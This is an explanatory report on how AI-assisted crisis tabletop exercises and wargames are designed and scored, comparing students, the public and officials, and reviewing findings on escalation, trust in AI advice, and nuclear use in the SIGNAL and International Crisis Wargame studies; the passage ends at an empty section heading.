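# What tabletop exercises with non-experts reveal about AI crisis decision-making

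## How AI crisis exercises work and who counts as a non-expert

AI crisis exercises are simulated emergencies in which people take the roles of officials, commanders or company executives and decide what to do. An AI system may advise the players, fight for them, play the enemy or cause the emergency. Governments, universities and research institutes run these exercises to learn how people might behave in crises that are too rare or too new to study directly. Many of the players have never worked in defense. This affects how to interpret the results, because students, diplomats and members of the public might escalate a conflict differently from defense specialists, and might trust a machine's recommendations more or less.

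In a recent example from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, a bipartisan group of US House members played the American government in a crisis over Taiwan set in the summer of 2027. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the exercise took place on July 21, 2026, and a custom AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played China. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI firms were also privately gaming out the political aftermath of a catastrophic AI event, and OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold preparedness exercises.

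The results can reach policymakers but may not influence their decisions. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 2023 that the Defense Department uses wargames widely to inform its decisions. But in 1964, the national security adviser, the director of the CIA and the Air Force chief of staff took part in the Sigma games, which simulated American intervention in Vietnam and pointed to a long and expensive war. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution, said in an interview with the institution that the officials ignored the results and kept advocating the policies that had failed in the game.

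Few exercises get players like those. *How to Make Elite Experiments Work in International Relations*, by Dietrich, Hardt and Swedlund, says that international relations scholars for decades dismissed experiments on elites as too risky, too costly or too difficult. Games are also expensive to run. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* says an analytical game for the US government typically costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. So researchers often recruit whoever is available, which at a university means students.

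### Four ways to stage a crisis

People use the terms "tabletop exercise" and "war game" loosely. CSIS called its July event a tabletop exercise, while the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) called it a war game. Black and Darken (2024) note that wargamers share no common definition of wargaming.

Five people play the cabinet of Norland, a fictional coastal state. Their briefing is two pages and a map. Power has failed at Norland's main port, and a neighbor, Sudland, has sent warships to sea for what it calls a routine drill. The facilitator assigns the roles of prime minister, defense minister, foreign minister, intelligence chief and head of the electricity grid, and the team talks for twenty minutes. The foreign minister wants to call Sudland, while the defense minister wants the fleet out of harbor before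 dark.

Then the facilitator passes round a page from a decision-support system, software that gives decision-makers information or recommendations they may accept or reject. The system attributes the blackout to Sudland's navy with 80% confidence and recommends a cyberattack on that navy's communications. The team has ten minutes to decide. It rejects the cyberattack, puts its own ships on alert and makes the telephone call. In the debrief, the facilitator asks who found the 80% figure convincing, who did not, and what would have changed their minds.

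A single session like this is a tabletop exercise, a facilitated discussion in which participants take roles and decide how to respond to an unfolding scenario. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* sets out a basic form for US emergency managers in which the scenario stays the same however the players respond. If Norland's cabinet had launched the cyberattack, the facilitator would still have moved on to the same debrief.

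A wargame is a simulated conflict in which human players make decisions and also face some consequence of them. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, proposed a stricter four-part test, which Tecott (2022) quotes in *Article Review 157*: human players, immersed in scenarios, bounded by rules and motivated by outcomes that follow from their choices. In the Norland case, a second team might play Sudland and answer the alert with its own. Or an adjudicator, a member of the game staff, might rule that a Sudland captain saw the ships leaving harbor and opened fire. Adjudicators have a good deal of power, and Tecott warns that they work under time pressure, out of sight and with aims of their own, and sometimes steer a game toward the outcome they want.

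To find out whether the AI made a difference, a researcher needs an experimental wargame, in which many teams play the same game with one feature varied at random. Half the cabinets might receive the 80% estimate from an AI, and the other half the same estimate, word for word, from a human analyst. If the two groups' decisions differ by more than chance would explain, the source of the advice is the likely cause.

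A survey experiment applies the same logic to a questionnaire. Two thousand people, each alone at a screen, read a paragraph about the blackout and choose the response they favor. Researchers randomly assign the source of the estimate each person sees. Respondents don't have to persuade a cabinet, and nobody from Sudland responds to their choices.

These last two designs differ in sample size more than it may seem. In an experimental wargame the team usually makes the decision, so researchers count teams rather than players. Schneider's International Crisis Wargame, which tested how cyber weaknesses in nuclear command systems affect a crisis, ran for three years and had 580 players but only about 115 teams. If a researcher split 115 teams into two equal groups, and about half of all teams chose force, the groups would have to differ by roughly 18 percentage points for the result to be statistically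 significant by the usual test. With 2,000 survey respondents, a difference of about 4 points would be enough.

### What "expert" runs together

In this comparison of studies, a non-expert is a participant without a career in defense or military affairs. The definition is convenient but rather crude, since it counts an ambassador who has spent thirty years negotiating ceasefires as a non-expert. At least four kinds of experience could change how someone plays the Norland crisis, and a participant may have some of them without the others.

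| Participant | Defense career | Government crises | Diplomatic skill | Knowledge of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student of politics | None | None | From the classroom | Mostly as a user |
| Diplomat | None | Often considerable | High | Varies widely |
| Military cadet | Training, but no career yet | None | Little | Varies; taught at some academies |
| AI engineer | Usually none | Usually none | Little | High |

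The engineer might be the only person at the table who asks what the 80% means and what data it is based on, and the diplomat might be the only one who knows how Sudland's foreign ministry would interpret the phrase "routine precaution." Classing both as non-experts and averaging their choices would hide what each contributed.

Cadets are hard to classify as experts or non-experts, which matters because they stand in for the military in some of the best-known research. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with university-educated members of the public of about the same age. The cadets had done basic military training, but they also scored much higher on a 0-to-1 index of AI background (0.41 against 0.25), and 59% of them had an education in science or engineering, against 36% of the public. If the two groups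 treat a machine's advice differently, the reason could be military training, AI classes, or an education in science or engineering. Calling the cadets "military" doesn't distinguish between these explanations, though statistical controls help to do so, within limits.

People with defense careers also play differently from one another. Schneider found that officers in South America were more likely than NATO players to make early, aggressive attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces in the same game. In the Hoover Institution interview, she tentatively attributed this to the fifty years that people have spent talking to NATO officers about nuclear stability. Her general impression is that expertise matters more the more technical or tactical a game is, and less in games of broad strategy. This is her judgment from long experience designing games, and it gives reason to expect that expertise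 will matter less in an exercise simulating a cabinet discussion than in one where players read a radar screen.

*Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes a disagreement among scholars about who needs to play. One camp wants policy elites to take part before drawing any inference about strategic decisions, while another is far more willing to substitute ordinary people. Reddie and colleagues do not take a side.

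### Measuring escalation

Escalation is a move to a more forceful or wider conflict. Researchers infer it from the actions players choose, and most begin with a list of possible actions. Norland's cabinet, for example, might choose among a diplomatic protest, sanctions, a naval alert, a blockade, a cyberattack and a missile strike. *Red Lines and Grey Zones*, a study of military decisions by language models, drew its list from military precedent so that the options would resemble ones real commanders have faced, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025).

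The list of options can influence the result. If five of the six options involve force, a team that picks at random will look warlike. Letting players write their own orders avoids that problem, but someone then has to judge whether an order like "position the fleet to deter" is a threat or a precaution. Reddie and colleagues ask whether games with a list of options and games with open responses give comparable results.

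An escalation ladder ranks actions by severity and gives each rung a number. This lets a researcher compare teams that chose different actions, but the scores are less precise than they look. If sanctions score 2, a naval alert 4, a blockade 5 and a missile strike 7, a team that imposes sanctions and then fires a missile totals 9. A team that orders an alert and then a blockade also totals 9, although only the first team has attacked anyone. The numbers show the order of severity, but the step from 4 to 5 may not be as large as the step from 5 to 6.

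Researchers can also record simpler outcomes, such as whether a team used force and, if so, in which round it first did. In a cyber game with more than 250 students, officials, officers and company employees, Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano scored only whether each player's response was escalatory. This yes-or-no measure is easy to interpret but loses most of the detail, because a team that nearly went to war is scored the same as one that never considered it.

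Whichever measure a study uses, non-experts can differ from experts in how much they escalate overall or in how much a feature of the exercise changes their choices. Suppose 40% of student teams use force when a human analyst gives the warning and 50% do when an AI gives it, while the figures for officials are 20% and 30%. The students use force more often, but the AI warning raises the use of force by 10 percentage points in both groups. This change, caused by the feature that the researchers vary, is called the treatment effect. In this case, a researcher could use the student results to learn whether AI advice makes crises more dangerous, but not to estimate how often real cabinets would use force.

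Testing whether two treatment effects differ takes far more data than measuring one. It requires four groups: students with and without the AI, and officials with and without it. If the 115 teams from the earlier calculation were split evenly among these groups, the two effects would have to differ by about 37 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual level. Few wargames have enough teams to detect a smaller difference.

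### Measuring trust

The easiest way to measure trust in AI is to ask people about it. Kahn and colleagues gave respondents seven statements about whether AI is exciting, dangerous, sinister or more accurate than people, and combined the answers into a score. In a behavioral measure, the participant makes a judgment, sees the system's advice and can then change the answer.

People who report similar trust in AI can behave differently. In the aircraft-identification task that Kahn and colleagues used, cadets and the public had almost the same combined scores for stated trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59), but cadets changed their answers only a little over half as often. The groups did differ on the individual trust questions. On balance, the public agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the cadets disagreed.

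Changed answers are more informative when the researcher knows which advice was right. Automation bias, which is relying on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants, can lead to two kinds of error. A team makes an error of commission when it acts on bad advice. For example, the cabinet accuses Sudland because the system attributes the damage to Sudland, even though the head of Norland's grid has a photograph of a burned-out transformer at the port. If nobody inspects the transformer because the system raised no alarm, that is an error of omission, which experiments that always supply advice cannot detect.

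Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject an automated recommendation they would do better to follow. If the system had correctly diagnosed a burned-out transformer and the intelligence chief had dismissed the diagnosis on the grounds that machines do not understand Sudland, that would have been algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues describe a real case from 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

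Calibrated trust means relying on a system only as much as its reliability warrants. A cabinet with calibrated trust would rely on the software to identify faults in the grid, where it has a long record of being right, but would want separate evidence before believing its claims about Sudland's navy, where it has no track record. Such calibration is difficult because users get little practice catching the errors of a system that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy.

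Even a well-scored behavioral measure leaves some doubt about motive. A participant who ignores correct advice may distrust the machine or may be confident in their own first answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of aversion cannot fully separate the two. Differences between groups are similarly ambiguous, because people who are good at a task have less reason to take anyone's advice about it.

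Few studies measure escalation and trust together, partly for the practical reason that researchers need a right answer to score automation bias. When participants identify aircraft on a screen, the researcher knows whether each one is friendly or hostile. In a crisis game, nobody knows whether Norland ought to blockade Sudland, so researchers can't say whether a cabinet that followed the AI's advice to do so relied on it too much. The game can record whether players followed the AI, but to judge whether they should have, its designers must plant a fact that the AI gets right or wrong, such as the cause of the blackout.

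### What each design gives up

In *Wargames as Data*, Reddie and colleagues describe a "wargamer's trilemma," a three-way trade-off among analytical utility, contextual realism and engaging play. Analytical utility means that a researcher can isolate causes and measure effects. Contextual realism is faithfulness to the world outside the game. Play is engaging when the participants care what happens. Improving one of these tends to weaken the others. If the Norland crisis had fifty more realistic options, the researcher would need many more teams to find a pattern. If it had only a single choice, the players may stop caring and may then choose almost at random. Having the defense minister plan the fleet's rations would make the game more realistic but nearly unplayable.

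Survey experiments sit close to the analytical corner. They are cheap enough to repeat at scale, but they lack engagement and a live opponent. Respondents face almost no consequences and tend to describe what they ideally would do more than what they actually would do. Real crises are at the far end. They are fully realistic and their participants are fully engaged, but researchers cannot control what varies, and governments keep much of the record secret. Reddie and colleagues do not place the one-off tabletop exercise on their diagram. It probably belongs near real crises. The discussion can be rich and the players absorbed, but a single session has no comparison group, so it cannot show that the AI or the players' backgrounds affected what happened.

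Wargames fall in the middle, a position Reddie and colleagues compare to Goldilocks. They build wargames themselves, and the comparison is a little generous because individual games differ so much. Island Intercept, a game about Taiwan, has players on both the American and Chinese sides, cards for cyber capabilities and an umpire with dice. It is engaging, but it makes it easy for players to act out a caricature of Beijing. Fictional countries reduce that risk but don't remove it. In SIGNAL, an online game about nuclear escalation, players treated the large unnamed country at the top of the map as Russia.

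The International Crisis Wargame, by contrast, uses fictional countries and a scripted adversary. Every team faces the same events, and a team's choices in the first round don't affect the second. This makes the teams easy to compare, but it is hard to reconcile with the four-part definition that Schneider helped write, under which players' choices are supposed to have consequences.

Tecott raises a more basic objection. Wargames may be more realistic than questionnaires, but she argues that it is still a leap to assume players think as policymakers would under the stress of a crisis that could destroy cities. The objection applies to generals as well as undergraduates, since neither group believes that anyone will die.

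The trade-off makes it harder to compare experts with non-experts, because designers adjust the game to suit the players. In 2026, George Mason University's Schar Strategic Gaming Project ran a Taiwan crisis game for graduate students of mixed backgrounds, aiming for as much realism as possible "without excessive granularity." That approach is sensible for teaching, but if students play a simplified crisis and officers play a detailed one, a difference in how far they escalate may come from the game rather than the players. Separating the two effects requires a study that gives both groups the same crisis.

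## Students, the public and officials given the same crisis

Researchers compared how officers and students respond to the same crisis long before crisis exercises included AI systems. Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006), in *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World*, gave a counterterrorism problem to a group of military officers and then repeated the experiment with students at a public university in the United States. More than a third of the students recommended doing nothing, compared with fewer than 10% of the officers.

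Fewer than two-thirds of the students wanted to act, a share more than 20 percentage points lower than the officers'. But acting didn't have to mean attacking. In a crisis like Norland's blackout, telephoning Sudland and firing a missile would both count as acting. The officers were more willing to act, but these figures don't show that they preferred more violent actions than the students who also wanted to act.

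Mintz and colleagues also found that the officers did less maximizing and more satisficing than the students. Maximizers compare all the options and pick the best, while satisficers decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard. In Norland, a satisficing defense minister might read down a list of six responses, choose "naval alert" in second place, and never think hard about the telephone call in fifth, which a maximizing student would consider. Satisficing isn't necessarily worse, since a team with ten minutes to decide may do better with a decent plan than with a full comparison.

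Mintz and colleagues concluded that the two groups are very different, and that using students to play national security officials can lead researchers to accept ideas that would fail with real decision-makers or reject ideas that would hold. Mintz and colleagues did acknowledge that students might represent the public.

The gap could arise because officers are usually older than students, because they chose a military career, or because they work in an institution that expects them to recommend a course of action. Comparing officers with undergraduates doesn't separate these explanations. It also doesn't show how a diplomat or a finance minister would have answered, and a real cabinet has more people like that than it has officers.

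### Many experiments, each run twice

A single scenario is weak evidence for a general rule about students and soldiers. Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, looked for a broader pattern in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022). He collected studies in which researchers ran the same randomized experiment on both political elites and either the public or a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit). The elites were current or former politicians, civil servants, military officers and people in similar positions. His collection contains 26 studies, including the one by Mintz and colleagues, and 162 comparisons, according to Guntermann and Lenz's *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* (2022).

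In each comparison, Kertzer tested whether the treatment changed elites' choices by a different amount from everyone else's. The difference was statistically significant in 39 of the 162 comparisons, or 24%. But at the usual 5% threshold, 162 tests would produce about eight false positives on average even if the groups never differed. After Kertzer applied a standard correction for this, 19 differences remained significant, or just under 12%.

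He also compared the two groups' opinions without any experimental treatment. He used twelve waves of American surveys, conducted between 1975 and 2018, that asked leaders and the public the same foreign policy questions. They covered 1,504 matched questions and 26,220 respondents. The correlation between the two groups' answers was weakest in 2016, at 0.38, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relationship.

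However, foreign policy leaders differ demographically from the public. For example, they tend to be older and to have spent longer in education. When Kertzer adjusted for demographic characteristics, the correlation was at least 0.76 in every wave. In 2016, the public's answers accounted for at least 58% of the variation in leaders' answers after this adjustment, compared with about 14% before it. Much of the apparent gap between leaders and citizens therefore came from differences in their backgrounds.

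Even if undergraduates answer differently from officials because they are 20 and the officials are 50, an exercise run with undergraduates will still produce different answers. But Kertzer's result suggests that older graduates from outside government might be better stand-ins for officials than undergraduates.

Two groups' answers can also be highly correlated and still differ by a large, constant amount. Suppose that 20%, 40% and 60% of the public support force in three crises, while 40%, 60% and 80% of officials do. The correlation is 1, but support for force is 20 points higher among officials in every crisis.

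### When a treatment moves nobody

Guntermann and Lenz, political scientists at Berkeley, accept Kertzer's count but question how much it shows. They removed 23 comparisons they considered unsuitable, most of them placebos, and combined similar results from the same study, which left 90. The average difference between elites and the public barely changed, but the share of comparisons with a significant difference after correction roughly doubled, to 23%.

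They also found that most treatments had no detectable effect on either group. Only 28 had a statistically significant effect on the public, and only 30 on the elites. This is a problem because two groups that both ignore a treatment will look alike. Suppose a researcher tells half the players that Sudland's president faces an election next month, and none of them takes it in. The treatment effect is zero among both students and officers, and the comparison counts as a match.

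| Comparisons included | Number that differed after correction |
|---|---|
| Kertzer's original set | 19 of 162 (12%) |
| Unsuitable comparisons removed, similar ones combined | 21 of 90 (23%) |
| Only treatments that moved the public | 12 of 28 (43%) |
| Only treatments that moved the elites | 19 of 30 (63%) |

The bottom two rows probably overstate the disagreement. They include only treatments that had a significant effect on one group, which favors cases where chance inflated that group's result but probably not the other's. This should be less of a problem for treatments that affected both groups, but Guntermann and Lenz found that 63% of those comparisons also differed. Where neither group had responded, only 7% differed. They warn that there are too few cases for strong conclusions.

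With small samples, researchers risk the opposite error of missing real differences. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that the average political science study has 11% statistical power, meaning it would detect a real effect about one time in nine. With power that low, researchers comparing officials with the public will usually find no significant difference, even if one exists.

Kertzer's evidence is therefore a reason to doubt that elites routinely respond to experiments differently from other people, but it does not establish that they respond the same way. It is also only loosely relevant to defense expertise, because many of the elites were politicians or civil servants who may never have worked in defense, and only some of the studies concerned foreign policy.

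### How often people choose force, and what changes their minds

Mintz's and Kertzer's findings can both be true because they concern different quantities. The gap of more than 20 points in the counterterrorism experiment is a difference in how often each group made a particular choice. Kertzer's 12% concerns treatment effects, meaning how much an experimental treatment changes a group's responses.

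Suppose that learning of an earlier attack by Sudland raises support for force from 30% to 40% among students and from 60% to 70% among officers. Officers' support is 30 points higher than students' either way, but the treatment effect is 10 points in both groups.

Anyone trying to predict a crisis needs to know the level of support for force. A forecaster who relied on the students' answers would expect 40% of officers to support force after learning of the earlier attack, when 70% would, and would wrongly predict that most would not. A researcher testing a theory, such as the idea that a history of attacks makes people more willing to use force, needs only the treatment effect, which here is the change in support caused by learning of the attack. The students' answers would have given that researcher the right result.

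Druckman and Kam (2009) defend the use of student samples in *Students as Experimental Participants*. From 1990 through 2006, a quarter of the experimental articles in general political science journals relied on students, as did more than 70% of those in specialized journals. Druckman and Kam argue that students distort a causal finding only when something about them changes how they respond to the treatment. Their simulations suggested that this happens in relatively few situations, and they would put the burden of proof on critics of student samples. They also think it matters more that participants take the experiment seriously than that they resemble the people the researcher wants to understand.

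This defense is persuasive for many experiments, but it could fail where students and officers make decisions differently, as Mintz and colleagues found they do. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether players favor whichever option is listed first. Maximizing students read the whole list, so the order hardly affects them, but satisficing officers may stop at the first acceptable option, so the order could affect them a lot. A researcher who tested only students would wrongly conclude that order doesn't matter for the people who make the decisions. The same reasoning applies to a decision-support system that puts its own recommendation at the top of the page.

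A group's initial support for action can also limit how much a treatment increases it. When more than 90% of officers already want to act, no warning can raise that share by as much as 10 points. Among the students in the same experiment, the share could have risen by more than 30 points. A warning that raised the students' share by 20 points could not have raised the officers' share as much, even if both groups had found it equally alarming. Comparing treatment effects is safest when neither group is close to unanimous.

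Druckman and Kam add that critics who focus on the participants may overlook a bigger problem with the setting. They cite experiments by Arceneaux and Johnson in which political messages had much less dramatic effects when participants could choose whether to receive them, as people can outside the laboratory. A crisis questionnaire usually gives every respondent the same intelligence estimate. Ministers choose which reports to read, so even an experiment on real ministers could exaggerate a report's influence by making sure that they all saw it.

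### Students at different universities

Much of this argument is about students as a single group, although a military college, a large public university and a small private one recruit quite different people. In *The External Validity of College Student Subject Pools in Experimental Research*, Lupton (2019) gave students at three universities the same survey experiment on crisis bargaining between states. The three groups differed substantially in their demographics but responded similarly to most of the treatments, and Lupton found little evidence that the demographic differences changed the treatment effects.

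The one clear exception was that the three groups' responses diverged when the scenario included information about a state's regime type, such as whether it was a democracy. This could matter a good deal for crisis exercises that name real countries. The Norland briefing gives no information about how Sudland chooses its leaders, but players in a game that names China or Russia already know the regime type. Lupton's evidence suggests that such a game might produce different results on different campuses, and a researcher who ran it on only one would not detect the difference.

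Agreement among three groups of students is also weaker evidence than it may appear. All were university students who had volunteered, so they could share a response that officers or older civilians would not. A researcher who extends the result to those people has to assume that the treatment affects everyone in much the same way.

When students and professionals do differ, the professionals don't always do better. One study that Guntermann and Lenz re-examined, by Leif Helland and colleagues, is titled "Seasoned Parliamentarians Perform Worse Than Students in a Lobbying Experiment." Lobbying is very different from a missile crisis, but the result is a reason not to assume that the professionals' answer is right and the students' is wrong.

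### When a team decides

Surveys record what people choose alone, so they don't show whether discussion in a cabinet would filter out the worst individual judgments. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) tested this in three large group experiments on biases that earlier researchers had linked to hawkishness, a preference for force over conciliation.

One of these is reactive devaluation, thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it. If Sudland offered a joint inspection of Norland's port, the ministers might suspect a trick, though they would have welcomed the same plan from an ally. Another is intentionality bias, the tendency to assume that other people's actions were deliberate. It would lead the cabinet to blame the blackout on sabotage before anyone had inspected the transformer.

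People also tend to take more risks when they face a loss. Suppose Norland can either give up two islands or fight, with equal chances of losing four islands and losing none. On average, Norland loses two islands either way. Someone who thinks of the situation as a loss is more likely to fight.

Groups were just as susceptible to these biases as individuals. Neither a hierarchy nor a more equal structure significantly reduced them. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones, and slightly more likely to end in dissent.

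In Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, said that the work challenges the idea of groups as a panacea. Kertzer applied it to the war in Ukraine, suggesting that Vladimir Putin might be willing to take greater military risks because the invasion had gone worse than he expected, and that group deliberation was unlikely to reduce that willingness. This is plausible, but applying the experiment to the Kremlin is a large extrapolation, since no participant risked real military losses.

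The results make surveys of individuals somewhat more useful for understanding cabinets, because at least these biases also appear in groups. They also weaken the case for adding non-experts to a team of officials in the hope that a more diverse group will be calmer. But a bias is a kind of treatment effect, so researchers can measure reactive devaluation, for example, by changing who makes the offer and seeing how much the answers change. Groups and individuals could therefore be equally biased and still differ in how often they choose force.

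A group might also do well in ways that these biases don't cover. In the Norland exercise, the head of the grid has a photograph of the burned-out transformer, and no other minister knows about it. A team that shares such facts could make a better decision than any of its members would alone, even if they all distrust Sudland as much as before.

### Neither reliably restrained nor reliably hawkish

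On this evidence, non-experts are not consistently more restrained or more hawkish than professionals. The students in the counterterrorism experiment were more restrained than the officers, at least in the sense that more of them preferred to do nothing, but the experiment covered only one scenario and one kind of professional. Guntermann and Lenz compared elites with other participants who had received no treatment across a wider range of questions, and found a correlation of 0.87 between their answers without adjusting for demographics. They single out the experiment by Mintz and colleagues as an important exception. Testing whether security experience affects a player's willingness to use nuclear weapons requires wargames that offer that choice.

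The gap between leaders and the public on the use of force can also depend on who else approves. *Why do opinion leaders misjudge public attitudes* (Busby, 2019) describes earlier experiments in which Busby and his colleagues asked American leaders and members of the public about sending US troops abroad. Support was higher when the United Nations had endorsed the operation than when the United States acted alone, and the increase was especially large among leaders. The treatment effect therefore seems to have differed between the groups, which Kertzer found to be uncommon.

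Professionals' impressions of the public are unreliable. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) used seven paired surveys from 2004 to 2024, covering 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the American public. The elites systematically thought the public was more isolationist than it was. That alone doesn't show that they underestimated support for using force, since someone can want more trade and foreign aid without wanting more wars. But Busby reports that opinion leaders also underestimated public support for military intervention, particularly when NATO endorsed it. Officials who expect a team of civilians to hold back in a crisis exercise may be making the same mistake.

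## Online and in-person wargames that test nuclear escalation

Few wargames let players use nuclear weapons and are played enough times to estimate how often players will. Two that are produced very different results. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) analyzes the online game SIGNAL, in which players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of games. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports results from the International Crisis Wargame, in which 9% of teams used them in the more dangerous of two scenarios and no team did in the other.

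SIGNAL recruited partly from the general public, while more than half of the players in the International Crisis Wargame were senior professionals. This difference in expertise could explain the gap, but so could the games' rules, which differed at least as much as the players did.

### How SIGNAL works

In SIGNAL (Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands), three players use web browsers to run the fictional countries of Green, Purple and Orange on a map of hexagonal cells. Green and Purple have nuclear weapons. Orange has none, but it gets slightly more resources and a bonus point to compensate. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) explains that the designers wanted to give players reasons to fight without forcing them to.

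Each of the five rounds begins with a signaling phase. Players put up to twelve tokens on cells where they might act, and lay up to eight action cards face down. The back of a card shows opponents whether it is for building, conventional force or nuclear weapons, but not the exact action or its target. Players pay for every card they lay, so even a threat they don't carry out costs them money. They can also send each other public or private messages and make whatever deals they like.

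In the action phase, the players take turns matching one card to one token. Suppose Green has laid a nuclear card and put tokens on a Purple city and a Purple iron mine. Purple knows that a nuclear strike may be coming, but not which target Green will choose or whether Green is bluffing. A conventional attack can fail by chance, but a high-yield nuclear weapon always destroys its target and removes six cells from the map for the rest of the game.

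The software then updates each country's income, food supply and score. Players earn points for infrastructure, resources and keeping their home territory, and each player's score also depends on how the other two are doing. The player with the highest score after the fifth round wins. An online game takes about an hour, compared with four hours for a board-game version.

Reddie and Goldblum's data cover 425 games and 1,275 players, of whom 850 had nuclear weapons in the game. The players came from a convenience sample, an experimental laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The designers also recruited national security and military personnel, so SIGNAL's players were a mix of these professionals and members of the public.

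### New weapons in the game and in a survey

Reddie and Goldblum wanted to know whether smaller or more specialized nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. Some strategists think leaders would be more willing to use such weapons. Others think the weapons strengthen deterrence, because an enemy is more likely to believe a threat to use a small weapon than a threat to destroy a city.

In 209 games, chosen at random, Green and Purple had only high-yield weapons. In the other 216, they also had precise low-yield weapons, which destroy a single cell, and electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable infrastructure for one round.

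The results are given as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In games with only high-yield weapons, the log-odds of nuclear use were 0.981. This equals odds of about 2.67 to 1, which means that players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of these games. The new weapons raised the log-odds by 0.021, which increased the rate of nuclear use by less than half a percentage point. The standard error was 0.218, so the data are compatible with anything from a decrease of about 9 points to an increase of about 8.

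A parallel survey produced very different results. Reddie and Goldblum asked 208 people to advise a fictional leader as an adversary planned a military base nearby, an unidentified attacker launched a cyberattack, and a nuclear threat followed. The share of respondents who recommended nuclear use was 33% when only high-yield weapons were available and 64% when the new weapons were available as well.

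An odds ratio can compare these effects by dividing the odds of nuclear use in one group by the odds in the other. A ratio of 1 means no difference. In the survey, the new weapons multiplied the odds of nuclear use by 3.7, with a 95% interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 2.1 to 6.6. In the game, the ratio was 1.02, with an interval of 0.67 to 1.57. The intervals don't overlap, so imprecision in the game's estimate is unlikely to explain the whole discrepancy.

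The survey's list of options may partly explain this. Respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked, and those with the new weapons had three nuclear options instead of one, so they had more chances to include a nuclear strike. Far fewer respondents made a nuclear strike their first choice. The share was 9% with only high-yield weapons and 15% with the new ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

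The survey respondents also had no opponent who could retaliate, and they may have paid less attention. Schneider and colleagues compared an online session of their own wargame with a survey that used the same material. In the wargame, 97.5% of participants answered questions about the scenario correctly, against 73% in the survey.

Reddie and Goldblum also tested whether players would substitute smaller nuclear weapons for larger ones. In the survey, the share of respondents recommending high-yield weapons fell from 33% to 20% when smaller ones were available. In the game, players used high-yield weapons in 71% of games without the smaller ones and 69% of games with them, a difference that could easily be chance. A survey can therefore suggest that a new military technology will greatly change behavior even when a game against live opponents shows little sign of it.

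### Whether security experience changed play

Before playing, participants reported whether they had worked in national security and whether they knew about nuclear issues. Reddie and Goldblum tested whether either answer predicted nuclear use, after accounting for age, sex, education and politics. Their coefficients are easier to interpret as odds ratios, with 95% intervals calculated by exponentiating the coefficient plus and minus 1.96 standard errors.

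| Characteristic | Outcome | Coefficient (standard error) | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player has worked in security | Player uses nuclear weapons first | 0.062 (0.214) | 1.06 | 0.70 to 1.62 |
| Player reports nuclear knowledge | Player uses nuclear weapons first | −0.303 (0.171) | 0.74 | 0.53 to 1.03 |
| One more player in the game has worked in security | Someone uses a high-yield weapon | 0.337 (0.149) | 1.40 | 1.05 to 1.88 |

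The estimated link between having worked in security and being the first to use a nuclear weapon is close to zero, but the interval is wide. In the games without new weapons, about 36% of armed players were the first to use one. If that were the rate for players who had never worked in security, the rate for those who had could be anywhere from 29% to 48%, so they might be noticeably less likely to use one first or considerably more likely.

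Reddie and Goldblum call the differences associated with education, knowledge and security work negligible, and mention Kertzer's finding that elites and the public rarely respond differently to experiments. "Negligible" is too strong. For security work, the data show no detectable difference, but they don't rule out one large enough to matter in a crisis.

Players who reported knowing about nuclear issues were somewhat less likely to strike first. This is weak evidence at best, because the result is significant only at the 10% level and the confidence interval just includes 1. Knowledge was also self-reported, so the measure may reflect players' confidence as much as their knowledge.

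The result for high-yield weapons is statistically significant and points the other way. Each additional player with security experience multiplied the odds of high-yield use by 1.4, which would raise a rate of 71% to about 78%. But the analysis treats each game as a single unit and counts experience among all its players, including Orange, who has no nuclear weapons, so the result doesn't show whether the experienced players were the ones who used the weapons. If a former defense official played Orange and only negotiated while two students used high-yield weapons on each other, that game would still count as one with both security experience and high-yield use.

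It could also be a fluke. Reddie and Goldblum's fullest models of the game contain 30 coefficients for players' characteristics, enough for one or two to look significant by chance. Another reason for caution is that games with more conservative players had less high-yield use, while conservative survey respondents were more likely to recommend nuclear use.

Reddie and Goldblum also report estimates of whether each armed player used a nuclear weapon at any point, but this is a less reliable measure of individual behavior than first use. The constant (0.981) and the effect of the new weapons (0.021) are exactly the same as in the whole-game analysis, probably because the data count both armed players as users whenever either of them fired.

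### Points, anonymity and a known last round

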